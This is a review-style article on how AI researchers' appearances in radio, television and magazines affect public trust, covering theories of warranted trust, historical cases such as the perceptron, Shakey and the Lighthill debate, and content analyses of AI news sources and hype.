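# AI researchers in broadcast and magazine media, and the effect on public trust

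## What the coverage consists of, and what trust can mean

AI researchers at universities and companies appear on radio and television and in popular magazines. They give interviews, comment on other people's work and take part in documentaries. These appearances are a form of public engagement, the term for any communication between researchers and people outside their field.

In AI100's *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, part of a 2021 report from a long-running Stanford University study of AI, a panel of academics complained that AI researchers engaged too little with the public. The panel held up climate scientists, who were once reluctant to talk to the media, as a model. It also warned against hype (public claims stronger than the evidence), because public support for AI had already gone through booms and busts. According to AIhub's *AI UK* (2023), speakers on a conference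 panel about science journalism two years later also advised researchers to make themselves available to reporters and write their own comment pieces.

News items about "AI" may concern AI science, AI products or AI-driven science. AI science is research on AI itself. In May 2026 AIhub, a website that explains the field to general readers, ran one such piece on how a system can plan long sequences of actions inside a learned model of the world. AI products are the systems that people buy and use. The next day AIhub ran a story about a study in which half of AI health answers were wrong, though they sounded convincing. AI-driven science is research, in any field, in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work. AIhub's example was a biochip that uses deep learning to detect tiny amounts of genetic markers for heart disease and other illnesses.

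Reporters often switch from one to another. The conference speakers complained that coverage of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, focused on students cheating in exams and gave little attention to how companies built the models or where the training data came from. Someone who watches such an item learns about a product but almost nothing about the science, and may still judge the scientists by it.

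### From paper to audience

Many appearances begin with a research paper. A press office at the university or company writes a release about it, a producer or editor picks it up, and a reporter asks for an interview. Exaggeration can begin with the release. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of 462 university press releases on biomedical research. A third or more overstated the paper's causal claims, its health advice or its relevance to humans, and the overstatements passed largely intact into the news. These figures may not hold for AI, where companies write many of the releases. The speakers at the 2023 conference thought journalists too often took company releases at face value.

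Other appearances begin with a phone call. The University of Bristol tells its researchers to ask what the journalist wants and agree a time to talk later, but warns that most deadlines are hours away. Broadcasters often speak to contributors beforehand. A programme maker in the Royal Society of Biology's *How to....Talk science on TV or Radio* describes a pre-interview to make sure the story will come across, and says that contributors learn the areas of discussion but generally not the questions. For researchers preparing for a media interview, the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Desk Guide* (2025) includes a checklist and a section on contentious science.

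How much control the researcher keeps depends on the format. The University of Oxford's *Advice for researchers on giving media interviews* lists as an advantage of live interviews that nobody can cut them before broadcast. But the researcher does not choose the questions or the other guests, and cannot take back a clumsy sentence.

Editing matters a great deal in a recorded documentary, because a crew may film for two hours and use forty seconds. Under Ofcom's *Fairness*, the part of the British broadcasting code on the treatment of contributors, programme makers should tell contributors whether their contribution will be live or edited and, if they offer a preview, whether the contributor can change anything. The BBC's *Fairness, Contributors and Consent*, in an edition from around 2011, promised a fair and truthful representation of what contributors said. It did not normally allow previews,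 and it told staff not to guarantee that a recorded interview would air.

More people shape a story in print. Sense About Science USA's *A Media Guide for Scientists* (2016) lists what journalists do between the interview and the finished story: further interviews, writing, fact-checking, copy-editing, finding a headline and collecting pictures, sometimes within hours. A magazine feature usually takes longer, and a fact-checker may call the researcher to confirm a number or a job title. The researcher can correct factual errors during that call, but has no say over the headline or any critic quoted in the story.

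### Five objects of trust

Trust involves a person and someone or something they depend on. Schäfer (2016), in *Mediated trust in science*, follows sociologists in describing it as a substitute for knowledge and control, a leap of faith made by people who cannot check or influence what scientists do. Few of them have direct contact with a scientist, so they get their impressions from newspapers, magazines, broadcasts and the internet, each of which they may or may not trust. Schäfer therefore wants survey researchers to distinguish between trust in individual scientists, scientific institutions, science as a system and the media.

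Surveys of trust in AI need to ask separately about AI systems, AI researchers, AI companies, particular findings, and news outlets. In an invented television programme, a university researcher puts 50 medical questions to a chatbot and gets 15 dangerous answers. She says plainly that 50 questions make a small test and that a newer version might do better. The company behind the chatbot refuses an interview. A viewer could finish the programme with more trust in the researcher and the channel, because she was frank about the limits of her work and the channel let her be. The same viewer would probably trust the chatbot less and the company less still, and would think the finding plausible but in need of a bigger test. A pollster the next morning would record a fall in trust by asking "Do you trust AI?" and a rise by asking about AI researchers.

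Surveys about scientists in general do not settle how much people trust AI researchers either. Sobkowicz cites a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists, but describes pockets of strong distrust on particular subjects, such as vaccines in France. Survey respondents rate AI researchers below scientists in general. Industry funding also matters, because many of the people whom reporters quote on AI come from industry. In a 2019 American survey that Sobkowicz quotes, 58% said that such funding made them trust research findings less.

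### When trust is warranted

More trust is an improvement only where the person or system deserves it. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the aim is to align trust with trustworthiness and mistrust with untrustworthiness.

In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus set out the conditions under which a member of the public has warranted trust in a scientist about a claim. The scientist must believe the claim and communicate it honestly and completely, either directly (by appearing on television, for instance) or through the media. The claim must also come from reliable research, meaning research whose methods make the claim sufficiently likely to be true. The listener must treat the scientist's word as a strong reason to believe the claim, though one that other evidence could outweigh. She must also have good reasons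 for thinking the research reliable and the scientist honest. Someone who trusts a bad study because of misleading evidence may be blameless, but on this account her trust is not warranted.

Irzik and Kurtulmus treat trust as a matter of degree, with more reliable research meriting more trust. An accurate report of a weak result should therefore lower confidence in that result. Suppose a laboratory announces that its system detects a disease from scans, and a magazine then explains that the team tested it on 40 patients at one hospital. Readers who had already heard the claim should become less convinced of it. A study that counted every loss of confidence as damage would wrongly count the magazine's accurate reporting as harmful.

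Most viewers cannot assess a machine-learning paper. Under a scheme that Irzik and Kurtulmus take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, viewers can instead assess the scientist's qualifications and standing in the field, conflicts of interest, any past misconduct, and willingness to share data and answer critics. They can also ask whether trustworthy experts agree. A broadcaster can supply some of this information in a caption or a single sentence about who paid for the work.

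Agreement among experts is the hardest of these to use. In 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, debated how much knowledge engineers should build into AI systems and how much the systems should learn for themselves. Schipani points out in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that most science relevant to policy has not reached a robust consensus. If only consensus warrants trust, the public has to suspend judgement just when it wants advice. Schipani would instead base trust on whether scientists respond to new evidence and to the public's values, and would have journalists check that they do. An interviewer could apply this to a disputed AI question by asking each researcher what result would change their mind.

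The test is slightly different for AI systems. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a user's trust warranted if it would change with the system's actual trustworthiness. A user's trust in a good system can therefore be unwarranted if the reason for it is bad. For example, a viewer won over by a charming demonstration would have trusted a worse system just as much. Too much trust leads to misuse of a system, and too little leads to disuse.

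### Routes from coverage to trust, and the deficit model

Coverage might change trust in several ways. People may learn from it, or they may get used to a subject or a face until it seems less strange. Framing, the choice of which aspects to stress, may also matter. For example, the AI100 panel objected to stories of an AI "race" between the United States and China because such stories hide the people who make the decisions and suggest that nobody can steer the technology.

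Psychologists divide judgements of an expert into competence, honesty and goodwill, and viewers can rate the same person differently on each. They may find a company scientist brilliant and still wonder whose interests the company has in mind. In 2016 Schäfer wrote that scholars did not yet know which portrayals of science in the media produce trust, and that nobody had studied how trust builds up over long periods.

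The assumption that knowledge is the main route to trust is called the deficit model. Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* describes the classical version, which holds that if experts pass facts to laypeople, the facts will fill gaps in knowledge, improve attitudes and increase trust. The Royal Society's Bodmer report of 1985 promoted the idea in Britain. Many scientists still hold it. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 84% called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science.

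The main objection is that people also judge who is talking to them and whether that person has listened. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists tried to impose restrictions on sheep farming in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers thought the scientists ignored local differences in fallout and knew little about how hill farms worked. More facts from the same scientists would not have answered that complaint. Wang adds that information about alcohol and cancer has changed what people believe without changing how much they drink. Since about 2000, British institutions have talked more about a deficit of trust, which they hope to repair through public participation. Wang complains that this newer version often keeps the old division between experts and everybody else.

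Survey data give the deficit model a little support. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and allowed for age, sex and education. The average link between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. People with more general knowledge of science tended to have more favourable attitudes to science in general (0.14) and slightly less favourable attitudes to environmental science, but their attitudes to genetically modified food were about the same as other people's. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people and found a link of 0.158, positive in 143 of 144 countries. The 2024 study's measures were rough. One knowledge question asked only whether the respondent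 had ever heard of a vaccine, and the attitude questions were about the benefits of science, not trust in anybody.

Neither analysis covers AI. Genetically modified food may be a closer comparison than science in general, because it is also a disputed technology sold by large companies. Attitudes to it were unrelated to people's general knowledge of science, but were somewhat warmer among those who knew more biology. Explaining the technology itself might therefore improve attitudes more than teaching science in general.

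### What each kind of study can show

In a content analysis, coders read or watch a sample of items and use fixed rules to record features such as who speaks and whether anyone mentions a risk. This describes the coverage but cannot show how anyone reacted to it. Coders who work from broadcast transcripts also miss the voices and pictures.

A survey that asks people only once which outlets they follow and whom they trust cannot establish whether the outlets affected that trust. If viewers of science programmes trust AI researchers more than non-viewers do, the programmes may have raised their trust, people who already trusted researchers may have chosen the programmes, or a university education may explain both. Analysts can adjust for education if the questionnaire asked about it, but not for causes it left out. The links between knowledge and attitudes that Allum and colleagues and Sturgis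 and colleagues report have the same weakness.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people again months or years later. They can then compare each person's answers over time, which removes fixed differences between people, such as schooling, and see whether a change in viewing came before a change in trust. This is better evidence of cause but not proof, because a scandal or a popular new chatbot may alter both viewing and trust between surveys, and the people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

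Only a survey experiment tests cause directly. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts or clips and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the material. The weakness is that participants see something they might never have chosen, usually once, and answer within minutes. Results from a written text may not carry over to radio or television, where the audience also judges a voice or a face.

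Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people rate their trust from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations means that two groups' averages differ by 4 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the group with the higher average would show more trust than a person picked from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 times if there were no effect. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the same effect would appear if one person in five moved up one step and the rest gave the same answer as before.

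## Historical records: press and television reports of early AI research, 1958 to 1973

According to a common account of early AI, researchers and reporters promised too much, and the field lost trust and money when the promises failed. The account is often unclear about whose trust was lost. Other scientists, funding officials and the general public read different things, and one group could lose confidence while the others did not. Surviving newspapers, magazines, letters and a review for a British research funder, from three episodes in 1958, 1970 and 1973, allow a partial check of the account.

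### The perceptron, 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that learns to recognise patterns by changing its connections. According to the encyclopedia entry *Frank Rosenblatt*, he first simulated it in 1957 on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The Navy, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to reporters in July 1958.

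Rosenblatt made large claims himself. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the world was about to see a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a look back at old magazine coverage, attributes to him the stronger claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

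The New York Times ran the headline "New Navy Device Learns By Doing". On 13 July it followed with "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", the headline that opens Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Other papers were more sensational. One chose "Shades of Frankenstein!", according to punctum books' page for *Perceptron*, a recent book on the machine. The New Yorker was admiring, and seems to have let Rosenblatt joke about the machine's limits. Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025) reuses an interview, apparently from that magazine, in which the interviewer asks what the perceptron is not capable of. "Love," Rosenblatt answers. "Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short."

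At first, scientists outside the project had only preliminary reports to compare with the press coverage. Rosenblatt's journal article, *The perceptron*, appeared in Psychological Review in November 1958, four months after the Navy's event.

In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), written in March 1961, Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He quoted a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a Frankenstein monster, and remarked that such headlines were "hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence". People also kept asking him how "Perceptron" was performing, as if it were a single machine rather than a class of theoretical networks.

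This preface is decent evidence that the publicity did harm, but the harm was among scientists. Rosenblatt was explaining why colleagues had reacted badly to his research, and he gave other reasons too. He admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. He thought it was perhaps more important that colleagues had mistaken his aim, which was to model the brain, not to invent a pattern-recognition device. He also had an obvious interest in blaming reporters, since some of the language that embarrassed him in 1961 resembles what he had written in 1958. punctum books blames the overselling on the funders, the press and the inventor.

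The Navy, at least, kept funding perceptron research after the headlines. It began supporting the work in Buffalo in July 1957, a year before they appeared, and Rosenblatt dates its support for a second programme, at Cornell University in Ithaca, to September 1959, 14 months after them. Perceptron research did decline later, but this is usually explained by a mathematical critique that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in 1969.

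### Shakey in Life magazine, 1970

A year after that critique, Minsky became the subject of a publicity dispute of his own, which began with a robot he had not built. From 1966 to 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute in California worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera and touch sensors. In its 20 November 1970 issue, Life (1970) invited readers to "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person" (the magazine dropped the "e").

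Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as predicting, "with quiet certitude", a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. No tape or notes establish which account is correct.

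Darrach's account calls for caution. He called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing as he was, and he gave it an "ego". He reported that other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable a bit wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but that all of them agreed such a machine would come. A hurried reader would have remembered this agreement rather than the computer experts he mentioned several pages later, who seriously doubted that circuits would ever capture the finer workings of the human mind. Perhaps he did not count them as AI researchers.

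Even if the quotation was inaccurate, researchers were still too optimistic, provided Darrach reported the colleagues fairly. Their more cautious forecast was fifteen years from 1970, and no such machine existed by 1985.

Darrach's description of Shakey was sober in places. He reported that the robot understood about 100 words of written English and could not hear. But he also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the moon for months, gathering rocks and planning its own bridges, without direction from Earth. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes a robot that depended on a large remote computer and operated in a set of rooms furnished with blocks and ramps. The museum calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, but not a practical tool.

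There is little evidence of what effect Darrach's Life article had. The Shakey project ended in 1972, two years after the article, but the timing doesn't show that the article contributed to its end. Readers also had other sources of information about the robot. SRI's own account, *Shakey the Robot*, mentions a New York Times article in April 1968 and a picture in National Geographic in the same month as the Life feature. Anyone trying to trace a change in public opinion to Darrach's article would have to allow for this other coverage.

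Later writers have continued to repeat the forecast. *This week in The History of AI*, a blog item, repeats it in its headline and then calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Such retellings may have damaged the field's reputation more than the original article did, because later readers know that the forecast did not come true in time. But they are not evidence of what Life's subscribers thought in 1970.

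### Lighthill on the BBC, 1973

The British episode is the one where money was plainly at stake. The head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of university research in Britain, asked Sir James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He said he had known little about AI, and his verdict was harsh. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), an Edinburgh University page, dates the report to July 1972 and the televised debate to June 1973.

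John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford University, prepared for the debate by writing *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), saved on 22 June. In it he defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how humans or animals carry them out. He thought Lighthill had not considered this definition, even to reject it. Someone who judged AI only by its useful products, or by what it revealed about brains, would see no point in experiments that aimed at neither.

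The BBC used Lighthill's conclusion as the programme's title, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. It opened its listing with old predictions that robots would rival or outstrip people by the year 2000, and asked whether these dreams were fading. Three scientists joined Lighthill in the theatre of the Royal Institution in London: McCarthy; Donald Michie, professor of machine intelligence at Edinburgh; and Richard Gregory, a neuropsychologist from Bristol. Sir George Porter chaired the event before an invited audience.

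The programme was part of Controversy, a series of 29 programmes broadcast between 1971 and 1975. According to Cole (2017), science television had not previously shown scientists disagreeing face to face and then taking questions from an audience, and critics liked the format. It gave viewers a long argument between named experts, which the perceptron headlines and the Life feature had not offered. But the programme's title presented one side's case, which the other speakers then had to answer.

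In a letter to the producer, Dominic Flessati, McCarthy (1974) called the BBC's editing of the debate fair and the tape representative, and thought the cuts had on the whole improved it. (The letter is dated January 1973, before the debate took place, but the computer file is from January 1974, so he probably wrote the old year by habit.) He had one "minor grumble". The BBC had kept his remark that he did not identify AI with his own career, but had cut the comment that made it a joke, in which Lighthill said that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy thought that a scientist who knew more physics than AI could have used that comment to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism. The cut was small, but it shows how a fair edit can still remove information that helps viewers judge an expert.

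The research council (SRC) had Lighthill's report for most of a year before the televised debate, so the programme did not prompt the report. In August 1973, the newsletter of an American society of AI researchers, SIGART (1973), carried an item headed "SRC Threatens British Robot Research". This item appeared after both the report and the debate, so its date does not show which of them led to the threat. British AI lost support in the following years, and the report is much more likely to be the cause than the debate. Lighthill wrote it at the request of the people who awarded the grants, and it gave them reasons to refuse, whereas television viewers had no part in awarding grants.

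The broadcast may still have made it easier for officials to act on advice they already had. To support this weaker claim, a historian would need council minutes or correspondence in which somebody mentions the programme.

Public controversy may have helped the field in some ways. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a content analysis of articles about AI in Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to the early 1970s, presents disputes over claims about AI as helping to build the idea of a thinking machine. However, many of the magazines' readers were scientists and engineers, and the analysis did not measure what readers believed.

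### Martin's headlines and surveys

C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, tried to connect press language directly with public opinion. Her 1993 article "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" compared newspaper descriptions of early computers with surveys of what people thought of them. Her *ENIAC* (1995) reworked much of that article around the February 1946 unveiling of ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania.

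At the demonstration, ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second, then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shell would have taken to land. For the 1995 paper, Martin gathered 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and looked mainly at the headlines. She recorded the nouns, adjectives and verbs that reporters used for the machine. They often called it a "brain" or a "robot" and described it as fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious. One Philadelphia paper reported that it "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

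Martin then turned to surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. In all of them, she wrote, a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers can think as a human being thinks, that there is no limit to what computers can do, and that computers are strange and frightening. She concluded that the press had shaped these attitudes by raising expectations, which left people disappointed and even distrustful when computers fell short.

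The survey answers resemble the headlines, but this does not show that the headlines caused them. The earliest survey came seventeen years after the ENIAC headlines, and nobody had asked the public about thinking machines before 1946, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. As Martin describes them, none of the surveys compared people who had read such stories with people who had not. The 1981 survey questioned Australians, few of whom can have seen the Philadelphia papers. Films and advertising also used the same images. Martin cites earlier research that treats the press as a contributing cause of public attitudes rather than the main one.

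Her collection also has a bias. The articles came from the papers of two computer inventors, which ended up in the records of a lawsuit, and she assumed the articles were representative. Some of the language came from outside the press. In 1946, a British government department announced a planned computer as a "New Automatic Brain". Some scientists objected to such language. The physicist Douglas Hartree criticized the term "electronic brain" in a letter that The Times of London printed.

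The harm attributed to the headlines is also unclear. Martin suggests that the "awesome" image may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work, but she also argues that the excitement over ENIAC helped computers to spread. Each effect may have occurred in different people, but her evidence cannot separate the two. People can also be in awe of computers without distrusting them. The 1963 survey found that people saw computers as both useful and awesome, and someone who believes that a machine is cleverer than people may trust it too much.

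Another survey from the period suggests that the public was not turning against the technology. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976), published in the magazine Creative Computing, found that 37% of adults thought computers dehumanise society, compared with 54% in a survey four years earlier. The two surveys may have reached different sorts of people, so the size of the fall is doubtful. Both surveys were about computers, and neither figure measures trust in the researchers who made them.

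### The missing audience

Archives mostly preserve the work of the people who made the coverage and those who appeared in it. A historian can use them to establish what Rosenblatt claimed before the reporters arrived, or which of McCarthy's lines the BBC cut. Records of funding decisions also survive, as do scientists' reactions in prefaces and letters. Ordinary readers and viewers left far fewer records. Letters to newspapers may not reflect the wider public's views, since they came from people who cared enough to write, and one of them, Hartree, was an expert.

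The famous episodes are also a poor sample of the coverage. People remember the Life feature because its forecast failed so badly, while a dull, accurate article from the same month would not have become famous. Systematic counts, such as a study of Dutch newspapers from 1950 onward, are a better guide to what an ordinary reader saw.

A more direct record may exist for the Lighthill debate. In the 1970s the BBC had a department that estimated how many people watched its programmes and asked panels of viewers what they thought of them. A report on this broadcast could show whether viewers found Lighthill or his opponents more convincing. It could not show that anyone changed their mind without a measurement of viewers' opinions from before the programme.

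## Content analyses: who speaks about AI and how it is presented

Most systematic counts of AI coverage date from 2018 or later, and most of them cover newspapers.

### The Reuters Institute studies of 2018 and 2019

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, published two early counts. In 2018 Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a press release about the study, adds that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Elon Musk came up in 12% of them. (The release gives the 33% as a share of articles, but the institute's later study gives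 it as a share of unique sources.)

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) started from a list of researchers instead of a set of articles. In September 2019 they searched Google Scholar for people with a university email address who listed AI, machine learning or a similar subject, and took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They dropped one UK scholar whose data were unreliable, which left 299. They also left out Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954. Then they counted how often each name appeared with AI keywords in 34 UK and 80 US news outlets since 1980.

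A few scholars received most of the coverage. The ten most mentioned received 76.9% of all mentions in the UK and 70.0% in the US. 92 of the 149 UK scholars and 84 of the 150 US scholars had no mentions, although their work accounted for more than half of the citations. The ten most cited scholars in the US received only 3.6% of the mentions there.

Citations did not predict mentions in either country. But everyone on the list was already among the most cited people in the field, so the result only shows that reporters did not distinguish between eminent researchers and very eminent ones. Reporters may still have been much less likely to call an unknown researcher. Google Scholar citations are also a rough measure of standing, because they include citations of textbooks and are extremely high for physicists who sign papers with hundreds of colleagues.

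### Scholars with company jobs

Forty-nine of the 299 scholars (16%) had a paid job at a company, and they received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, scholars with a company job were mentioned about nine times as often as those without one. The ratio was about 8 in the UK and 11 in the US.

Brennen and colleagues also ran a negative binomial regression, a statistical model suited to counts in which most people have few or none and a few have hundreds. It gave ratios of 34.6 in the UK and 20.6 in the US, much larger than those from the plain averages. Unlike the averages, the regression adjusts for scholars' citations, career length, gender and field. These adjustments explain the difference, because a model with company jobs as its only factor would have reproduced the plain ratios.

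Career length could account for much of this difference. In the UK model, each extra year of research was associated with about 7% more mentions. Suppose a company scholar ten years into a career has 40 mentions and a university scholar thirty years into a career has 5. The company scholar has 8 times as many. But at 7% a year, the university scholar would have had only about 1.3 mentions at the ten-year stage, so the ratio at equal career length is about 31. Brennen and colleagues do not report whether the company scholars had shorter careers. Field also mattered in the UK, where scholars from outside computer science had almost five times as many mentions as comparable computer scientists.

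The large ratios are also very uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. Working for a company was clearly associated with more coverage, but "35 times" is only a rough estimate.

A company job does not necessarily bring coverage. Brennen and colleagues point out that companies were hiring prominent academics, so the fame may have come first. Their data do not show which came first, because they recorded each scholar's job in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980. A professor whom reporters had quoted for twenty years before Google hired her in 2018 would count as an industry scholar for the whole period.

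Some mentions may have had little to do with expertise. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, for example, had a university email address on Google Scholar. A business story that named someone like him would have counted the same as a story in which a reporter asked a researcher to explain neural networks.

A reporter can introduce someone who works for both a university and a company simply as a professor, so audiences may not know about the company job. People who say that industry funding lowers their trust in research would then have no reason to lower it. Brennen and colleagues counted names but did not record how reporters introduced the people named.

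### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 UK technology journalists, whose answers help to explain why so few researchers get so much of the coverage. Finding a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable, so reporters on deadline go back to people who have given them quick, interesting answers before. One journalist thought this was especially typical of broadcasting, where people find somebody who speaks well and has "a plausible manner", then stick with them for too long. This is plausible because a newspaper reporter can quote the one good sentence from a halting interview, while a live radio producer has to broadcast all of it. But it is one journalist's impression, and Brennen and colleagues did not count broadcast guests separately.

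Some of the journalists also admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, a practice that a tabloid reporter described as bordering on stealing. Part of the concentration may therefore come from copying rather than repeated interviews. Company press offices also contribute, and one journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some researchers are reluctant to talk to the media, but Brennen and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to journalists' habits.

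Women made up 6% of the scholars (18 of 299) and received 6.7% of the mentions, so overall, reporters mentioned them roughly in proportion to their small share of the list. Eight women received 11.4% of the mentions in the US, while ten women received 1.4% in the UK. According to the regression, women in the US had about four times as many mentions as comparable men, but with only eight women, one or two who are often in the news could produce that result. In the UK model, women had fewer mentions than comparable men, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One UK journalist's outlet had started to track the gender of the people it quoted, because reporters "always end up going back to certain people".

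A Dutch project may eventually show how these habits developed. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) is a content analysis of five newspapers over 75 years. Its preliminary results point to changes in the type, nationality and gender of the experts used as sources, but the conference abstract does not give the size or direction of these changes.

### Who interprets AI for readers

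In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) included the writers of articles, whom a count of sources leaves out. They collected 2,594 articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Eleven coders looked for frames, meaning interpretations of AI such as the idea that it will create wealth, and noted who voiced each one. About a thousand articles mentioned AI without interpreting it, which left 1,588 with frames.

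Journalists voiced 62.6% of the frames, business speakers 13.4% and scientific speakers 11.5%. Of the frames not voiced by journalists, business speakers had 36% and scientific speakers 31%, a much narrower gap than the 33% and 17% in the 2018 British study. This does not show that scientists had gained ground, because the studies covered different newspapers and countries, and the British study counted unique sources instead of frames. A professor who offers three interpretations in one article counts once in a tally of unique sources and three times in a tally of frames.

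Zai and colleagues then repeated the count with software and got a very different picture.

| Type of speaker | Share in the coders' count | Share in the software's count |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Science | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politics | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software searched for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence. Reporters seldom name themselves, so it missed most of their own commentary. It could also count a politician as a speaker because an article described something they did. The coders' figures are the better guide to who interprets AI for readers, though they involve judgement too. Agreement between coders about the type of speaker was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

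The coders found the progress frame most often, at 35.5%. This frame covers AI as a help in everyday life and also concrete dangers such as misuse or loss of privacy, though the dangers appeared less often in these newspapers. Scientific and technical uncertainty followed at 16%, then economic consequences at 13.1%. Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames.

Articles in which scientists spoke were more likely to stress uncertainty and to contain a frame that Zai and colleagues call "boon and bane", which covers both euphoric and apocalyptic accounts of AI. Zai and colleagues suggest that the two can occur together because an article may present a breakthrough, such as working out the structure of proteins, and then add that the system is not yet reliable. They suspect that most of these scientists were computer scientists, but could not establish each scientist's discipline.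 Some may have been biologists who use AI rather than develop it.

The journalists' large share is probably specific to written news. In a radio interview or television discussion, the reporter mostly asks questions and the guest does the interpreting. A researcher on air may therefore have far more influence over the framing than one quoted late in a newspaper article.

### The dispute over hype

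Communication researchers disagree about whether the news hypes AI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen argues that it does, because industry sources tend to lead the coverage and reporters often accept claims without questioning them. Besides the British figures, he cites a Canadian report that found very few critical voices in established news media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms. Nielsen was an author of both Reuters Institute studies, so his article is not independent support for them. *AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, attributes hype to the norms of journalism and digital media.

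By contrast, Nielsen reports that many computer scientists and technologists in private companies describe media coverage of AI as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Few contained what they call hype rhetoric, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, but most articles contained neither. Mass unemployment came up in five articles and a threat to humanity's existence in a few.

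Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. This lead depends heavily on The Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. 58% of its articles stressed benefits, compared with 38% in The New York Times and 29% in The Washington Post. Weighting the three newspapers equally gives about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

Benefits dominated more often in articles that quoted people with a stake in the AI system under discussion. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers who were developing the system in this group, as well as the company that sold it. Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 46% of those that also quoted other people, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The speaker's employer made less difference. Benefits dominated in 51% of the articles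 that quoted somebody from a company and 43% of those that quoted an expert from outside one, and at least 81 articles quoted both. An editor who wants an independent comment should therefore ask whether the researcher helped to build the system, because working at a university does not guarantee independence.

These percentages do not prove that the developers made the articles more favourable. Reporters may decide on the tone first and then choose sources to suit it, such as the developer for a cheerful product story or critics for a story about a biased system. Reporters could also supply the criticism themselves. In The New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

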